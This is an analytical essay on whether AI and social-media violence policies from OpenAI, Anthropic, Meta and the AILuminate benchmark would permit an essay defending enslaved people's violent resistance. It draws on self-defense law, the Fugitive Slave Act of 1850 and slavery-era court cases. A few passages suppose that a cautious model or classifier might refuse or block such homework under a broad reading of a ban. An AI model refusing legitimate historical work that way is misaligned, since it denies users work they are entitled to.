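# Do self-defense exceptions in AI violence policies cover violent resistance by enslaved people?

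## The question and the background it needs

Companies that run AI systems and social media platforms restrict content that promotes violence. Some of their policies include a self-defense exception, meaning any wording that exempts defensive violence, or speech about it, from the restriction. American slavery is a hard case for these exceptions. Enslavers claimed to own other people and held them by force. Slave catchers, who could be private agents or federal officers, seized people who had escaped to return them to slavery. Some of the people they held or hunted fought back, but the law of the time mostly favored the enslavers and slave catchers.

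A student might ask a chatbot to argue that people who had escaped slavery were right to shoot the slave catchers who came for them. The essay would have to defend killing people, some of whom were officers carrying out federal warrants, though the request looks like ordinary homework and few readers today would side with the slave catchers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, 2026, bar any use of the company's services for "terrorism or violence" and do not mention self-defense. Yet in a 2025 announcement about how its models should behave, OpenAI endorsed the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model causes no significant harm. A reader could therefore expect a refusal based on the ban alone, or an essay based on the announcement alone.

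### The documents that may govern the reply

Four kinds of document could bear on what happens to the student's request, and they address different parties.

A usage policy contains a developer's rules on what people may do with its AI products. OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access to its systems, and it lets them appeal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone who may be using its tools to plan or carry out violence. These rules bind users, but they also affect the model indirectly. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of such documents, developers frequently remove material relevant to forbidden requests from their training data, and many use human feedback to train their models to be less likely to produce forbidden output. A model can therefore learn to refuse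 a request because of a rule written for users.

A behavior specification is a developer's document on how its model should respond. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is an example. It gives the company a target for training and testing, and places no duties on the student. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model and leaves the rest of the product to other rules and safeguards. The Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules include prohibitions on behavior that could contribute to direct physical harm or violate laws, so how the model should treat an essay about the 1850s depends largely on whether the essay counts as contributing to harm.

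A model's refusal would not prove that the Spec required it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document, partly because training lags behind revisions and cannot cover every situation. OpenAI also revises the Spec often, so any claim about what it permits needs a date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's announcements, also lists a reorganization around five values on October 29, 2026.

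The hazard list behind a safety classifier is less visible to users. A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or violating, under a written policy or a fixed list of hazards such as violent crime and weapons. The list determines which label the classifier should attach and doesn't instruct the student or the chatbot. The company running the classifier decides how to act on the label, and might block the request, withhold the answer or send the conversation to a reviewer. Even if the chatbot would write the essay, the student might not receive it and would have no way to tell which component was responsible.

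Community standards are a platform's rules on what people may post. Meta's *Community Standards* cover Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, and an archived copy of their introduction says they apply to everyone and to AI-generated content. They would therefore apply to the student's essay once it was posted there, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They do not bind another company's chatbot, but they are useful for comparison because Meta's *Violence and incitement* standard has a clause on threats made in defense of oneself or another person, which OpenAI's usage policy lacks.

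### Self-defense in law

The term "self-defense" in these exceptions comes from criminal law, where its requirements are fairly settled. According to *Self Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law article, the standard doctrine justifies otherwise criminal force if the person using it reasonably believes it is necessary to protect against an imminent and unlawful attack. Courts also require the force to be proportionate to the threat. For example, a driver in a parking lot who sees a stranger swing a tire iron at his head and knocks the stranger down would meet these requirements.

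The threat has to be unlawful. *Justification* (2023), the New Jersey Courts' standard jury instructions on self-defense, defines unlawful force as force used without the person's consent in a way that would be a civil wrong or a criminal offense. The stranger's swing meets that definition. The driver would have a much weaker defense if the stranger were a police officer arresting him. *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, part of a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for states to draw on, rules out using force to resist arrest by someone the person knows is a peace officer, even if the arrest is unlawful. Whether the driver has a defense therefore depends partly on what the law allows the stranger to do.

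Imminence is the requirement that the threatened harm be about to happen when the defender uses force. A tire iron in mid-swing meets it, but if the stranger only threatened to come back next week, the driver could not track the stranger down and strike first. Some legislatures have loosened the requirement. Under the Model Penal Code, the defender must believe that force is "immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-304*, which accompanies a statute based on that rule, explains that the harm itself need not be imminent, so a defender may act without waiting for the assailant to load his gun.

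Necessity requires that no less harmful means would avert the threat. Under *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, a defender may not use deadly force if he knows he can retreat in complete safety, although he need not retreat from his own home. An alternative counts only if the defender can actually use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) gives the example of an expert karate chop that would harmlessly knock an attacker out. Other force can still be necessary for a victim who knows no karate.

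The imminence and necessity requirements usually give the same result, but they conflict when a person can see an attack coming and will have no chance to stop it later. *Self Defense Without Imminence* points out that the imminence requirement then forbids the only force that could protect the victim, and argues for dropping it. An enslaved person held captive for years could easily face this problem, since the best moment to resist may come when nobody is attacking or about to attack.

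Proportionality requires that the harm done in defense not be excessive compared with the harm it averts. New Jersey courts tell jurors that a slap would not ordinarily justify deadly force. The driver may knock down a man who threatens him with a tire iron, and perhaps do worse, but he may not shoot someone who has only pushed him. Deadly force generally requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm. The *Model Penal Code section 3.04* adds kidnapping and forced sexual intercourse, which both matter for slavery because the threat was often capture or rape rather than death.

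Defense of others is force used to protect a third person, and much the same conditions apply. A passer-by who tackled the stranger would have to show an unlawful threat to the driver, an immediate need to act, and a measured response. An exception limited to self-defense would cover a fugitive who fought off a slave catcher but not a neighbor who helped.

### Slavery law and the Act of 1850

The laws of the slaveholding states treated enslaved people as property whom enslavers could buy, sell and bequeath. Enslavers kept their claim even when people escaped to a free state, because the Constitution provided for the return of fugitives "held to service or labor". The Schlager Group's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* recounts that white southerners wanted a stronger law than the earlier legislation enforcing that provision. They got it in the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, one of the five bills in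 the Compromise of 1850. The American Battlefield Trust's *Fugitive Slave Act* explains that the new law required people who escaped to be returned even from free states and made the federal government responsible for finding and returning them.

The U.S. Congress' *Fugitive Slave Act 1850* set out the process for returning people who escaped slavery. Its ten sections refer throughout to "service or labor", never use the word "slave", and call the enslaver the "claimant". Federal commissioners, officials with some of a magistrate's powers, shared authority with judges to hear claims and issue certificates of removal (sections 1 to 4). Section 5 required marshals to execute the warrants and set a $1,000 fine for refusing. If a fugitive escaped from a marshal's custody, the marshal owed the claimant the "full value" of that person's service or labor, whether or not he had allowed the escape.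 Commissioners and the people they appointed could call on bystanders, and Congress commanded "all good citizens" to help when required.

Under section 6, a claimant or an authorized agent could obtain a warrant, or seize the person directly where that was possible without one. A judge or commissioner then decided the case "in a summary manner". The claimant could prove the case with written statements, but the alleged fugitive's own testimony was inadmissible. A successful claimant received a certificate authorizing "such reasonable force and restraint as may be necessary" to take the person back, and no court could interfere with the removal. Under section 10, a claimant could obtain a record beforehand from a court in the home state. That record counted elsewhere as conclusive proof of the escape and of the labor owed, so there was little left to dispute except whether the right person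 had been caught.

The fees in section 8 favored removal. A commissioner earned ten dollars if he issued a certificate and five if he did not, paid by the claimant either way. Under section 7, anyone who knowingly obstructed an arrest, attempted a rescue, helped a fugitive escape or hid one after notice faced up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, and $1,000 in damages to the claimant for each fugitive lost. Congress also expected resistance, so if a claimant swore that he feared a forcible rescue, section 9 required the arresting officer to escort the captive back to the state they had fled and to hire as many people as he thought necessary to overcome that force, at the Treasury's expense.

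The law of self-defense allows a person under attack to use reasonable and necessary force. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 allowed the person making the seizure to use such force. Someone who shot a slave catcher and claimed self-defense would have had to argue that the seizure was unlawful, even though a federal statute authorized it. But section 6 of the Act did not authorize a seizure by a stranger who had neither a claim nor a power of attorney from a claimant.

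### Moral, legal and policy questions

Slavery is wrong, but whether resisting it is lawful is a separate question, and so is what an AI company permits. These questions are easy to confuse.

Whether the resistance was morally justified depends on what the people involved did and threatened to do. Philosophers often ask whether a person is liable to defensive force, meaning that, because of what they are doing, proportionate force to stop them would not wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an attacker who is trying to murder someone out of jealousy. The victim would not wrong him by killing him, and he may not fight back. Theorists disagree about what makes him liable. The culpability account requires that he be to blame for the unjust threat. The responsibility account requires only that he be of sound mind, in control of himself and aware of the danger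 he creates. Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account requires only that he will violate the victim's right unless the victim harms him.

The responsibility and causal accounts easily cover a slave catcher with a drawn pistol. The culpability account applies less clearly, since a marshal might have sincerely believed he was doing his duty. But his warrant would at most reduce his blame, and would not give him a moral right to the person he had come to seize. Whether the resistance was proportionate still has to be decided in each case.

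Whether the resistance was lawful depends on the jurisdiction and the date. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave slave catchers legal authority for seizures that would be kidnapping today, and the Model Penal Code allows deadly force in self-defense against kidnapping. The same act of resistance could therefore be unlawful under one law and lawful under the other. A policy that forbids only "unlawful" violence is unclear about such cases unless it specifies which law applies.

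Whether a policy covers speech about the resistance depends on the policy's wording and the student's request. A court's verdict on the original shooting would not settle whether a ban on using a service for "violence" extends to the student's essay, which makes a moral argument about people long dead and urges nobody to use force now. A company can permit a detailed history of how slave patrols terrorized people, though that violence was indefensible, and refuse weapon-making instructions to someone with every right to defend themselves. OpenAI calls its rules "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". The term "self-defense" in a policy also doesn't have to mean what it means in court. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found the company's "recreational self-defense" exception for weapons instructions unclear, and asked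 Meta to specify who could rely on it and in what settings.

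## What current policies say about violence and self-defense

Suppose a slave catcher with a federal warrant breaks down a door and the person inside strikes him, and a user asks a chatbot to write that the person was right to do so. AI policies govern only what people and models write about violence like this. Whether a policy permits the text depends on a few words in its rule on violence.

These rules fall into four types. An explicit exception, such as the one in Meta's *Violence and incitement* standard, names self-defense and sets conditions for it. A lawfulness test forbids only unlawful violence, so it allows self-defense wherever the relevant law does. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that uses a test of this type. A flat ban, such as the one in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as of late November 2026, forbids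 violence without mentioning self-defense or the law. A targeted ban, such as the one in the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), applies only to promoting certain kinds of violence.

| Text | Type | Operative words | What the broken-door case turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, community standard | Explicit exception | Threats "in the defense of self or another human" | Who breaks in, and whether the speaker identifies him |
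| Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate 1.0 | Lawfulness test | "Unlawful violence toward people" | "Unlawful" |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Flat ban | "any act of violence or intimidation" | "Promote" |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Targeted ban | "extremist agendas that promote violence" | "Extremist" |

Only Meta's rule mentions self-defense, and Meta wrote it for people posting on social media. The three rules written for AI systems don't mention it, and neither does OpenAI's usage policy. An AI policy therefore can't be assumed to contain a self-defense exception, let alone one that covers violent resistance by enslaved people. But four documents are too few to show how common such exceptions are. Google, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral have their own terms, as does Meta for its Llama models.

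### An explicit exception and its conditions

Meta removes threats of violence, which it defines to include calls for action, expressions of hope and conditional statements. A fugitive from slavery who posted that he would shoot anyone who came to take him back would be making a threat under that definition. The self-defense clause could keep his post from being removed.

The clause has three conditions. The target must not be a child, someone the speaker singles out for a protected characteristic such as race, or someone identifiable by name or face. The speaker's threat must concern a home entry or "interpersonal violence", respond to an immediate threat, and be proportional to the violence it responds to. The potential effect on users' expression, which Meta calls "voice", must outweigh the risk of imminent violence.

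These conditions suit a homeowner who warns burglars in general that he keeps a gun, but they suit an enslaved person less well. She would usually know her enslaver's name, and a threat that named him would not qualify for the exception, even though he was the person she had most reason to fear. The proportionality condition also compares the threatened force with the violence on the other side, so a slave catcher who tied someone up without injuring them might have used too little violence to justify a lethal threat, although his captive faced a lifetime of slavery. The Model Penal Code avoids that result by listing kidnapping among the threats that permit deadly force.

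Meta also put the clause in an odd place, under the heading "We Remove". Read literally, the standard requires removing a defensive threat when it is proportional, responds to an immediate danger and has value as expression that outweighs the added risk. Those threats have the strongest case for staying up. Meta's general ban already covers other defensive threats, so the clause would add almost nothing if read literally. The condition about expression makes sense only as a reason to leave a post up. Meta probably means the clause as a permission, but both the American and British English versions of the standard list it under "We Remove".

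Even as a permission, the clause may be hard to rely on. It is one of the rules that Meta enforces only with additional information or context, while the general ban on lethal threats has no such requirement. A reviewer who saw only the fugitive's post might apply the ban without considering the exception.

The standard mentions self-defense in two other places, with fewer conditions. Meta removes admissions of serious violence except in a few contexts, including self-defense. This exception does not require an immediate threat, a proportionate response or an unnamed target, so the person who struck the slave catcher could post about the blow afterwards more freely than he could have warned of it.

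Meta's other mention of self-defense is in its rule on weapons. It removes instructions for making or using weapons that state a goal of seriously injuring or killing people, unless the context shows a non-violent purpose such as "educational self-defense". Its examples are combat training and martial arts. These partly address the Oversight Board's complaint that "recreational self-defense" was unclear, but they fit recreational training better than preparation to resist capture.

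Meta has another exception that could be broader than any of these. It does not prohibit "certain threats against violent actors, like terrorist groups", and it treats a hope that someone kills such people as non-credible unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. If slave catchers counted as violent actors, a post hoping for their deaths could stay up even if no one had broken down a door and no attack was in progress. However, Meta's examples all concern terrorists, and the standard does not define "violent actors".

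The chatbot's text about the broken door would probably not need an exception if someone posted it on Facebook, because a claim that a person was right to strike a slave catcher in the 1850s expresses no intention, hope or call for violence against a living target. That could change if the writer used the history as a coded threat against someone today. Meta lists references to historical violence as a sign of a veiled threat, but it also requires a contextual sign, such as a report from the target or confirmation from local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence.

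### Officers, slave catchers and forced labor

Meta's standard gives law enforcement officers two advantages. Meta removes threats against them whether or not the threats are credible. It also allows admissions of violence "committed by law enforcement, military or state security personnel", without requiring that the violence was lawful or defensive. A federal marshal could post that he had clubbed a fugitive during an arrest. Meta would remove the fugitive's warning that he would fight the marshal, unless the self-defense clause overrides the rule about threats against officers. Meta puts that clause and that rule in the same list and does not say which takes priority.

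A private slave catcher gets neither advantage. If he boasted about clubbing the fugitive, Meta would remove the post as an ordinary admission of violence, unless he could claim self-defense. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 makes the distinction between private slave catchers and law enforcement hard to apply, because commissioners could appoint people to execute warrants and those people could call on bystanders. It is unclear from Meta's standard whether a bystander forced to join a slave hunt would count as law enforcement.

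Meta has good reason to protect officers, who receive threats because of their work. But the protection depends on their status, regardless of what they are doing, so it works badly for a period when officers' duties included returning people to slavery.

Meta also removes threats and depictions of abduction, except for pleas for help by victims or their families and posts that inform, condemn or raise awareness. To a modern reader, a slave catcher's announcement that he was coming for someone would look like a threat of abduction. Meta does not say whether having a warrant would change how it treats such a post.

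Anthropic's policy is much stricter toward the marshal. The company forbids using its products to decide whom to arrest or detain, or to track a person's location without consent. It also forbids law enforcement uses that infringe people's freedom or human rights. A marshal who used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to find a fugitive would break these rules with or without a warrant. However, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions in contracts with some government customers, to fit their public mission and legal authorities. Catching fugitives was within a marshal's legal authority in the 1850s, so Anthropic could allow the search under such a contract if it judged the restrictions and safeguards adequate.

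OpenAI's Model Spec treats forced labor itself as violence. Under one of its "red-line principles", which apply to every deployment of the company's models, the models should never be used to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. The principle's examples of violence include torture, human trafficking and forced labor. Helping a slave catcher plan to seize someone would clearly violate it.

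AILuminate (Ghosh et al.) lists kidnapping as a violent crime but labor trafficking as a nonviolent one. This classification could affect who appears to be the aggressor. An enslaved person who strikes her enslaver in the fields is responding to violence if forced labor counts as violent, but otherwise she has used violence first.

### Lawfulness tests

MLCommons uses AILuminate to grade chatbots on their replies to prompts in 12 hazard categories. Under Ghosh and colleagues' definition of the violent crimes category, a reply may describe such crimes but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. Their examples of unlawful violence include murder, assault, battery and kidnapping.

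In the broken-door case, both the break-in and the blow could count as unlawful violence. Under the law of 1850, probably only the blow would count, and a reply calling it right would endorse a violent crime. Under present law, only the break-in would count, so a reply calling the blow right would be acceptable and a reply defending the slave catcher would not. The benchmark does not settle which law applies, because it treats all locales the same way and its definition does not specify a place or date for "unlawful".

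Some of the guidance for the benchmark's annotators, whose judgments set the standard for its automated evaluators, would help the student. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to assume benign intent when a prompt or reply is truly ambiguous, and to flag it for further review when they cannot decide. But they also tell annotators to set aside personal views and apply only the policy. An annotator who thought the blow was plainly justified could not accept the reply on that basis. She would have to find that the blow was lawful, or that calling it right did not endorse a crime.

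How long ago the blow happened has no clear effect on the result. Ghosh and colleagues permit false statements about people who have been dead for at least 25 years in the defamation category, and educational discussion of historical views in the hate category, but the violent crimes category has no similar provision for endorsing violence in the distant past. A short story would be safer than an essay, since under the guidance a character may encourage a crime that the chatbot may not encourage in its own voice. MLCommons intends the standard as a minimum and expects some developers to be stricter, so a reply that passes the benchmark could still break a developer's own rules.

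Developers also use legal terms, but for different purposes. Anthropic forbids using its products to break laws "in your jurisdiction", which refers to the law that applies to the user, not the law of the period under discussion. OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from facilitating "illicit behavior", for example by giving instructions or improving a user's plan. Neither rule should prevent an essay about the 1850s, since it breaks no current law and helps nobody carry out a plan.

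The rule on illicit behavior matters more for a person in forced labor today who asks how to fight her way out. OpenAI also requires the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. Both requirements are root-level rules, the Spec's term for its hard rules, and when two of these conflict, the model should default to inaction. If the model can't determine whether her resistance would be lawful, it might therefore not help her resist.

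In OpenAI's simpler example, a frightened user reports that someone is hanging around outside their home late at night and will not leave. The approved reply begins with advice to call emergency services. This is usually good advice, but it would not have helped the person behind the broken door, because the man outside had a federal warrant.

### Flat bans

Anthropic forbids users from facilitating or promoting "any act of violence or intimidation" that targets individuals, groups, animals or property. The word "any" covers both lawful and unlawful violence, and "intimidation" could apply to someone who only threatened a slave catcher with a poker.

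Anthropic's policy has no exception for self-defense, and the omission looks deliberate because the policy makes exceptions to other rules. It exempts authorized security research from its rules on hacking, journalism from its rules on surveillance, and clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from a rule on impersonation. All three exceptions have conditions.

Other parts of the policy support a narrower reading. The rule appears under the heading "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior", and inciting violence means urging people to commit it. "Targeting" suggests an aggressor who picks a victim, and someone resisting a slave catcher did not pick him. Anthropic also says the policy is meant to prevent real-world harm, and an essay cannot harm a slave catcher who died more than a century ago.

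The result therefore depends on what "promote" means. If promoting violence means urging people to commit it, the policy allows the essay. If it also includes arguing that past violence was right, the essay breaks the rule. So does an essay defending the slave catcher, since breaking in to seize someone is also violence. The broad reading is hard to accept because it would also forbid arguing that the Allies were right to land in Normandy. But the policy does not rule it out, and a cautious model or reviewer could adopt it.

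Anthropic separately requires a qualified person to review AI-generated advice on an individual's legal rights before that individual receives it. This covers advice to a present-day user on whether she may lawfully use force. Explaining what a law provides without applying it to her circumstances is exempt, so a chatbot could explain self-defense law in general terms without that review.

OpenAI's usage policy also bars violence with no exception, but in its statement on community safety, the company says it aims for ChatGPT to allow neutral questions about violence for "factual, historical, educational, or preventive reasons". It trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The essay fits neither description, because it takes a side but contains no tactics or plans.

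The lack of a self-defense exception could have more serious effects when a conversation concerns violence that has not happened yet. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This criterion is based on the danger to other people, whereas self-defense law considers the imminent threat to the defender. A woman in forced labor who wrote that she would stab her captor that night would therefore meet the criterion, just as an attacker would. Trained reviewers assess flagged conversations in context, so they might recognize her situation. A police visit might free her, although American officials in the 1850s might have returned a fugitive to slavery.

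### A ban on promoting extremism

Another root-level rule in OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to praise, endorse or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, but allows "critical, discouraging, or factual discussions" of them in contexts such as news reporting, historical analysis and education. Most of the rule's examples concern the terrorist group ISIS. The model should explain what ISIS is but refuse to write a recruiting pamphlet for it, even with a disclaimer.

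The person behind the door was trying to stay free and had no extremist agenda, so an essay defending the blow falls outside this rule and needs no exception. But the rule does not define "extremist". Defenders of slavery would readily have called abolitionists extremists, and a model could have more trouble classifying an organized movement than one man's blow. If a model did classify armed resistance to slavery as an extremist agenda, the allowance for historical analysis would not help much, because it covers criticism and factual discussion, while the user wants a text that takes the resister's side.

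OpenAI has published three versions of the Model Spec since October 2025. The December 18, 2025 version added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's release notes, the model should refuse violent immersive roleplay under these principles. A fifteen-year-old who asked to play the person behind the door might therefore be refused where an adult would not. The August 18, 2026 version dealt mainly with other matters, including false premises and the model's capabilities and limits.

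The version of October 29, 2026 made larger changes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. That could help a student whose homework mentions violence but is plainly not a threat. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the change log, whose main entries concern context, side effects, human oversight and style.

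The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged. However, the description of what root-level rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of private information or violations of applicable laws. That brings the Spec slightly closer to a lawfulness test, which could count against resistance that the law forbids. None of these accounts mentions a change to the rule on extremist agendas, so the 2025 wording may well still stand, though a summary could easily omit a small edit.

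thezvi also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show the model what to do in difficult cases. The ISIS examples from 2025 have the same weakness. Few people would hesitate over whether a chatbot should write recruiting material for ISIS, and the examples give a model no guidance on violence that was illegal at the time and that most people now consider justified.

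## Legal status: whose law decides that violence is unlawful

To apply a rule against "unlawful" violence, a reader first has to decide whose law applies. The choice hardly matters for most violence, because murder and assault are crimes almost everywhere, but it reverses the answer for violence under American slavery. In a slaveholding state before the Civil War, an enslaver could lawfully beat an enslaved person, who usually committed a crime by fighting back. Under present American law, holding that person in slavery would be a crime, and the person could use force in self-defense.

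AILuminate, the chatbot benchmark with a lawfulness test, does not specify which law applies. Court decisions from the slavery period show the consequences of applying the law of the time, and also that judges and lawyers disagreed about what that law was.

### The force an enslaver could use

Lydia, an enslaved woman in North Carolina, was legally the property of Elizabeth Jones. A man named Mann hired her for a year. According to the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State v. Mann* (1829), she committed a small offense and ran off while he was punishing her. He called to her to stop, and when she refused, he shot and wounded her. The state prosecuted him for battery. The trial judge told the jurors that Mann was guilty if they found the punishment cruel and disproportionate, because he had only a limited property interest in Lydia.

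The supreme court reversed the judgment against Mann. The full opinion, by Judge Thomas Ruffin, is in the Caselaw Access Project, an online collection of American court decisions. Ruffin held that a hirer had the same authority as an owner while the hire lasted, and that the state could not prosecute an owner for beating a person he enslaved unless a statute forbade it. As far as he knew, nobody in North Carolina had ever brought such a prosecution. He took this as the best evidence of how much power the community thought enslavers needed.

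The lawyers against Mann had compared him to a parent, a tutor or the master of an apprentice, who may use only moderate force. Ruffin rejected the comparison because those people have authority for the benefit of the young person in their charge, while slavery, he wrote, exists for the enslaver's profit and security and the safety of the public. He reasoned that nobody could persuade an enslaved person that she had a natural duty to work for someone else's gain, so only "uncontrolled authority over the body" would make her obey. Ruffin admitted that "as a principle of moral right, every person in his retirement must repudiate it." He applied the principle anyway and left it to the legislature to change the law.

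An enslaved person's resistance could make it lawful to kill him. *Mann* concerned a wound, but North Carolina had separate laws about killing, which the prosecution reviewed five years later in *State v. Will*, also in the Caselaw Access Project. A 1774 statute punished a first malicious killing of an enslaved person with a year in prison. A 1791 statute made the offense murder but exempted the killing of anyone "in the act of resistance to his lawful owner or master". An 1817 act then applied the ordinary common law of homicide. In another case in that collection, a judge told a jury that a master was justified in killing a servant who offered to resist him by force, and "much more" so if an enslaved man actually fought.

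The courts did set some limits, partly to protect owners. In a civil suit over the value to his owner of a man shot while fleeing, the judges held that the overseer who shot him had no right to use a deadly weapon, since the man was not resisting and would probably have returned or been caught within days. They thought the shot showed passion "rather than a desire to promote the true interest of his employers".

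### Will's manslaughter conviction

James Battle held a man named Will in slavery in Edgecombe County, North Carolina. On January 22, 1834, Will argued with an enslaved foreman over a hoe. NCpedia's *State v. Negro Will* recounts that Will broke the hoe and went to work elsewhere. Battle's white overseer, Richard Baxter, took a loaded gun, mounted his horse and told the foreman to follow with a whip.

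Will came when Baxter called him, but ran when he learned what Baxter intended. He had gone ten or fifteen steps when Baxter shot him in the back, inflicting a wound likely to kill him. Baxter then chased and caught him with the help of several enslaved men. Will used a knife to cut himself free and stabbed Baxter in the thigh and the arm, and the arm wound killed Baxter. The struggle ended within about eight minutes of the shot.

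The jury found these facts and left the supreme court to decide whether the killing was murder or manslaughter. The prosecution argued that an enslaved person's duty to submit had to be as broad as the enslaver's authority, or the law would "deny the enjoyment of a right" that it had granted. It concluded that lawful punishment could not count as provocation. But it conceded that an enslaved man could resist "unto death" if an enslaver wantonly tried to kill him, though killing after the danger had passed was, it said, murder.

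Justice William Gaston, writing for a unanimous court, held that Will was guilty only of manslaughter. He agreed that Baxter had authority to whip Will and that Will had breached a duty by running. Gaston wrote that if Will had killed Baxter while resisting capture before the shot, the crime would have been murder. But Baxter had no right to shoot, and would have been guilty of at least manslaughter if Will had died. After the shot, Will acted from the terror and resentment that any ordinary person would have felt, and Gaston refused to presume that such feelings were malice.

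Gaston stated that an enslaved man could defend himself against an unlawful attempt on his life, but he did not acquit Will on that ground. He reduced the crime to manslaughter because Will had acted in passion. According to the prosecution, Will's lawyers had not claimed that the killing was justified. Many accounts still describe the decision as a victory for self-defense. The North Carolina History Project's *State v. Negro Will (1834) and State v. Manuel (1838)* concludes that enslaved people had gained the right to defend themselves, "at least partly". Because manslaughter was still a felony, a chatbot that called the stabbing right would be endorsing a crime under a lawfulness test that used the law of 1834.

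In a later restatement of the rule, the judges wrote that Will had "every reason to suppose" that Baxter was trying to kill him, and repeated that an enslaved man could defend himself against such an attempt. They still described Will as guilty of manslaughter.

North Carolina's judges continued to disagree about how far the mitigation extended. In one case they accepted that an enslaved defendant could rely on the common law's distinction between malice and sudden passion, but did not accept that the same provocations counted when he had killed a white man. In *State v. Caesar* (1849), the court extended the mitigation to a friend who saw an enslaved man beaten and immediately killed the attacker without great cruelty. According to the Caselaw Access Project's summary, Ruffin, by then chief justice, dissented.

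### Celia's trial

Robert Newsom, a Missouri farmer, bought Celia in 1850, when she was fourteen, and raped her soon afterwards. According to Famous Trials, a website on historic court cases, he continued to rape her for five years. In 1855, pregnant and ill, she asked his daughters to make him stop and begged him to leave her alone. On June 23 he told her he was coming to her cabin that night. She hit him twice on the head with a stick, killing him, and burned his body in the fireplace.

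Celia's lawyers relied on an 1845 Missouri statute that made it a felony to take "any woman" unlawfully against her will and compel her by force "to be defiled". Missouri law also justified killing someone while resisting a felony. The lawyers asked Judge William Hall to tell the jury that "any woman" included "slave women, as well as free white women" (quoted by Caitlin in a guest post on the blog Executed Today). Hall refused, and he also rejected their request to allow an acquittal if Celia had believed she was "in imminent danger of forced sexual intercourse".

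Instead, according to Famous Trials, Hall told the jurors that Newsom's entering the cabin and "talking to her about having intercourse" gave Celia no right to kill him. This instruction does not mention slavery. Taken alone, it could mean that Newsom had not yet attacked her. The evidence on that point was mixed. Famous Trials describes him advancing on her as she retreated to a corner. In the trial record reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *State of Missouri v. Celia*, a man who questioned Celia in jail testified that she said Newsom was standing and talking when she struck him. Hall also told the jury to ignore testimony that Newsom had raised a hand to catch her after the first blow.

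Hall's refusal to apply "any woman" to Celia did depend on her status, or at least had the same effect as a ruling that did. If the statute did not protect enslaved women, Newsom was not threatening a felony, so Celia could not have been resisting one, however imminent his attack. The Missouri Encyclopedia states that before the war, no southern state's legal system recognized the rape of enslaved women as a crime. It adds that the defense threatened enslavers' control over enslaved women's reproduction.

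The jury convicted Celia of first-degree murder on October 10, 1855. Two months later the Supreme Court of Missouri refused to delay her execution, finding "no probable cause" for an appeal, and the state hanged her on December 21. The court's short order did not discuss self-defense or the meaning of "any woman", so the case shows how one trial judge treated an enslaved woman's defense but established no reasoned appellate rule. Under a statute based on the Model Penal Code, which allows deadly force against forced sexual intercourse, Celia's lawyers could have argued self-defense.

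### The *Amistad* and the *Creole*

In 1839, the Spanish schooner *Amistad* was carrying 53 Africans from Havana to another Cuban port. Slave traders had kidnapped them in Africa a few months earlier, and two Spaniards, José Ruiz and Pedro Montez, had bought them in Havana. The captives revolted, killed the captain and spared Ruiz and Montez on condition that they help steer for Africa. The two men steered toward the United States instead, and an American naval brig seized the ship off Long Island.

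Spain wanted the captives back under a 1795 treaty requiring each country to return merchandise rescued from pirates or robbers. According to a summary of the decision on the legal information website Justia, the Supreme Court asked whether the captives were merchandise, whether they had been rescued from pirates or robbers, and whether Ruiz and Montez had proved ownership. The Court was willing to treat people as merchandise if Spanish law recognized them as slaves. But Spain had abolished the African slave trade and declared people brought to its dominions through it to be free, so the captives had never been lawful slaves. They were not pirates or robbers either, and the ownership papers were fraudulent. The Court declared the captives free on March 9, 1841.

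The Court's decision in the *Amistad* case was narrow. The National Archives' *Teaching With Documents* notes that Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the opinion, had earlier endorsed a right of "all human beings in extreme cases to resist oppression". In the opinion, he asserted only a right to resist "unlawful" slavery. The Court was also deciding claims to property and salvage, and nobody was on trial before it for killing the captain.

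Antonio, who was also on board, was the captain's slave under Spanish law, and his case shows how much depended on legal status. The trial court allowed a claim to him by the captain's representatives, and the government did not appeal that part of the ruling. The Schlager Group's *United States v. Amistad* explains that the decision freed the Africans but not Antonio.

Eight months after the decision, captives on the American brig *Creole* also rebelled. The historians Sorrell and Berry, writing for History.com, say the ship was carrying 134 people from Virginia to be sold in New Orleans. American law allowed this domestic trade. Sorrell and Berry contrast it with the *Amistad* voyage, which they say broke the American ban on importing slaves. They are right that the voyages differed in legality, but the Supreme Court had found that no American slave trade act covered the *Amistad* captives,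 and relied on Spanish law instead.

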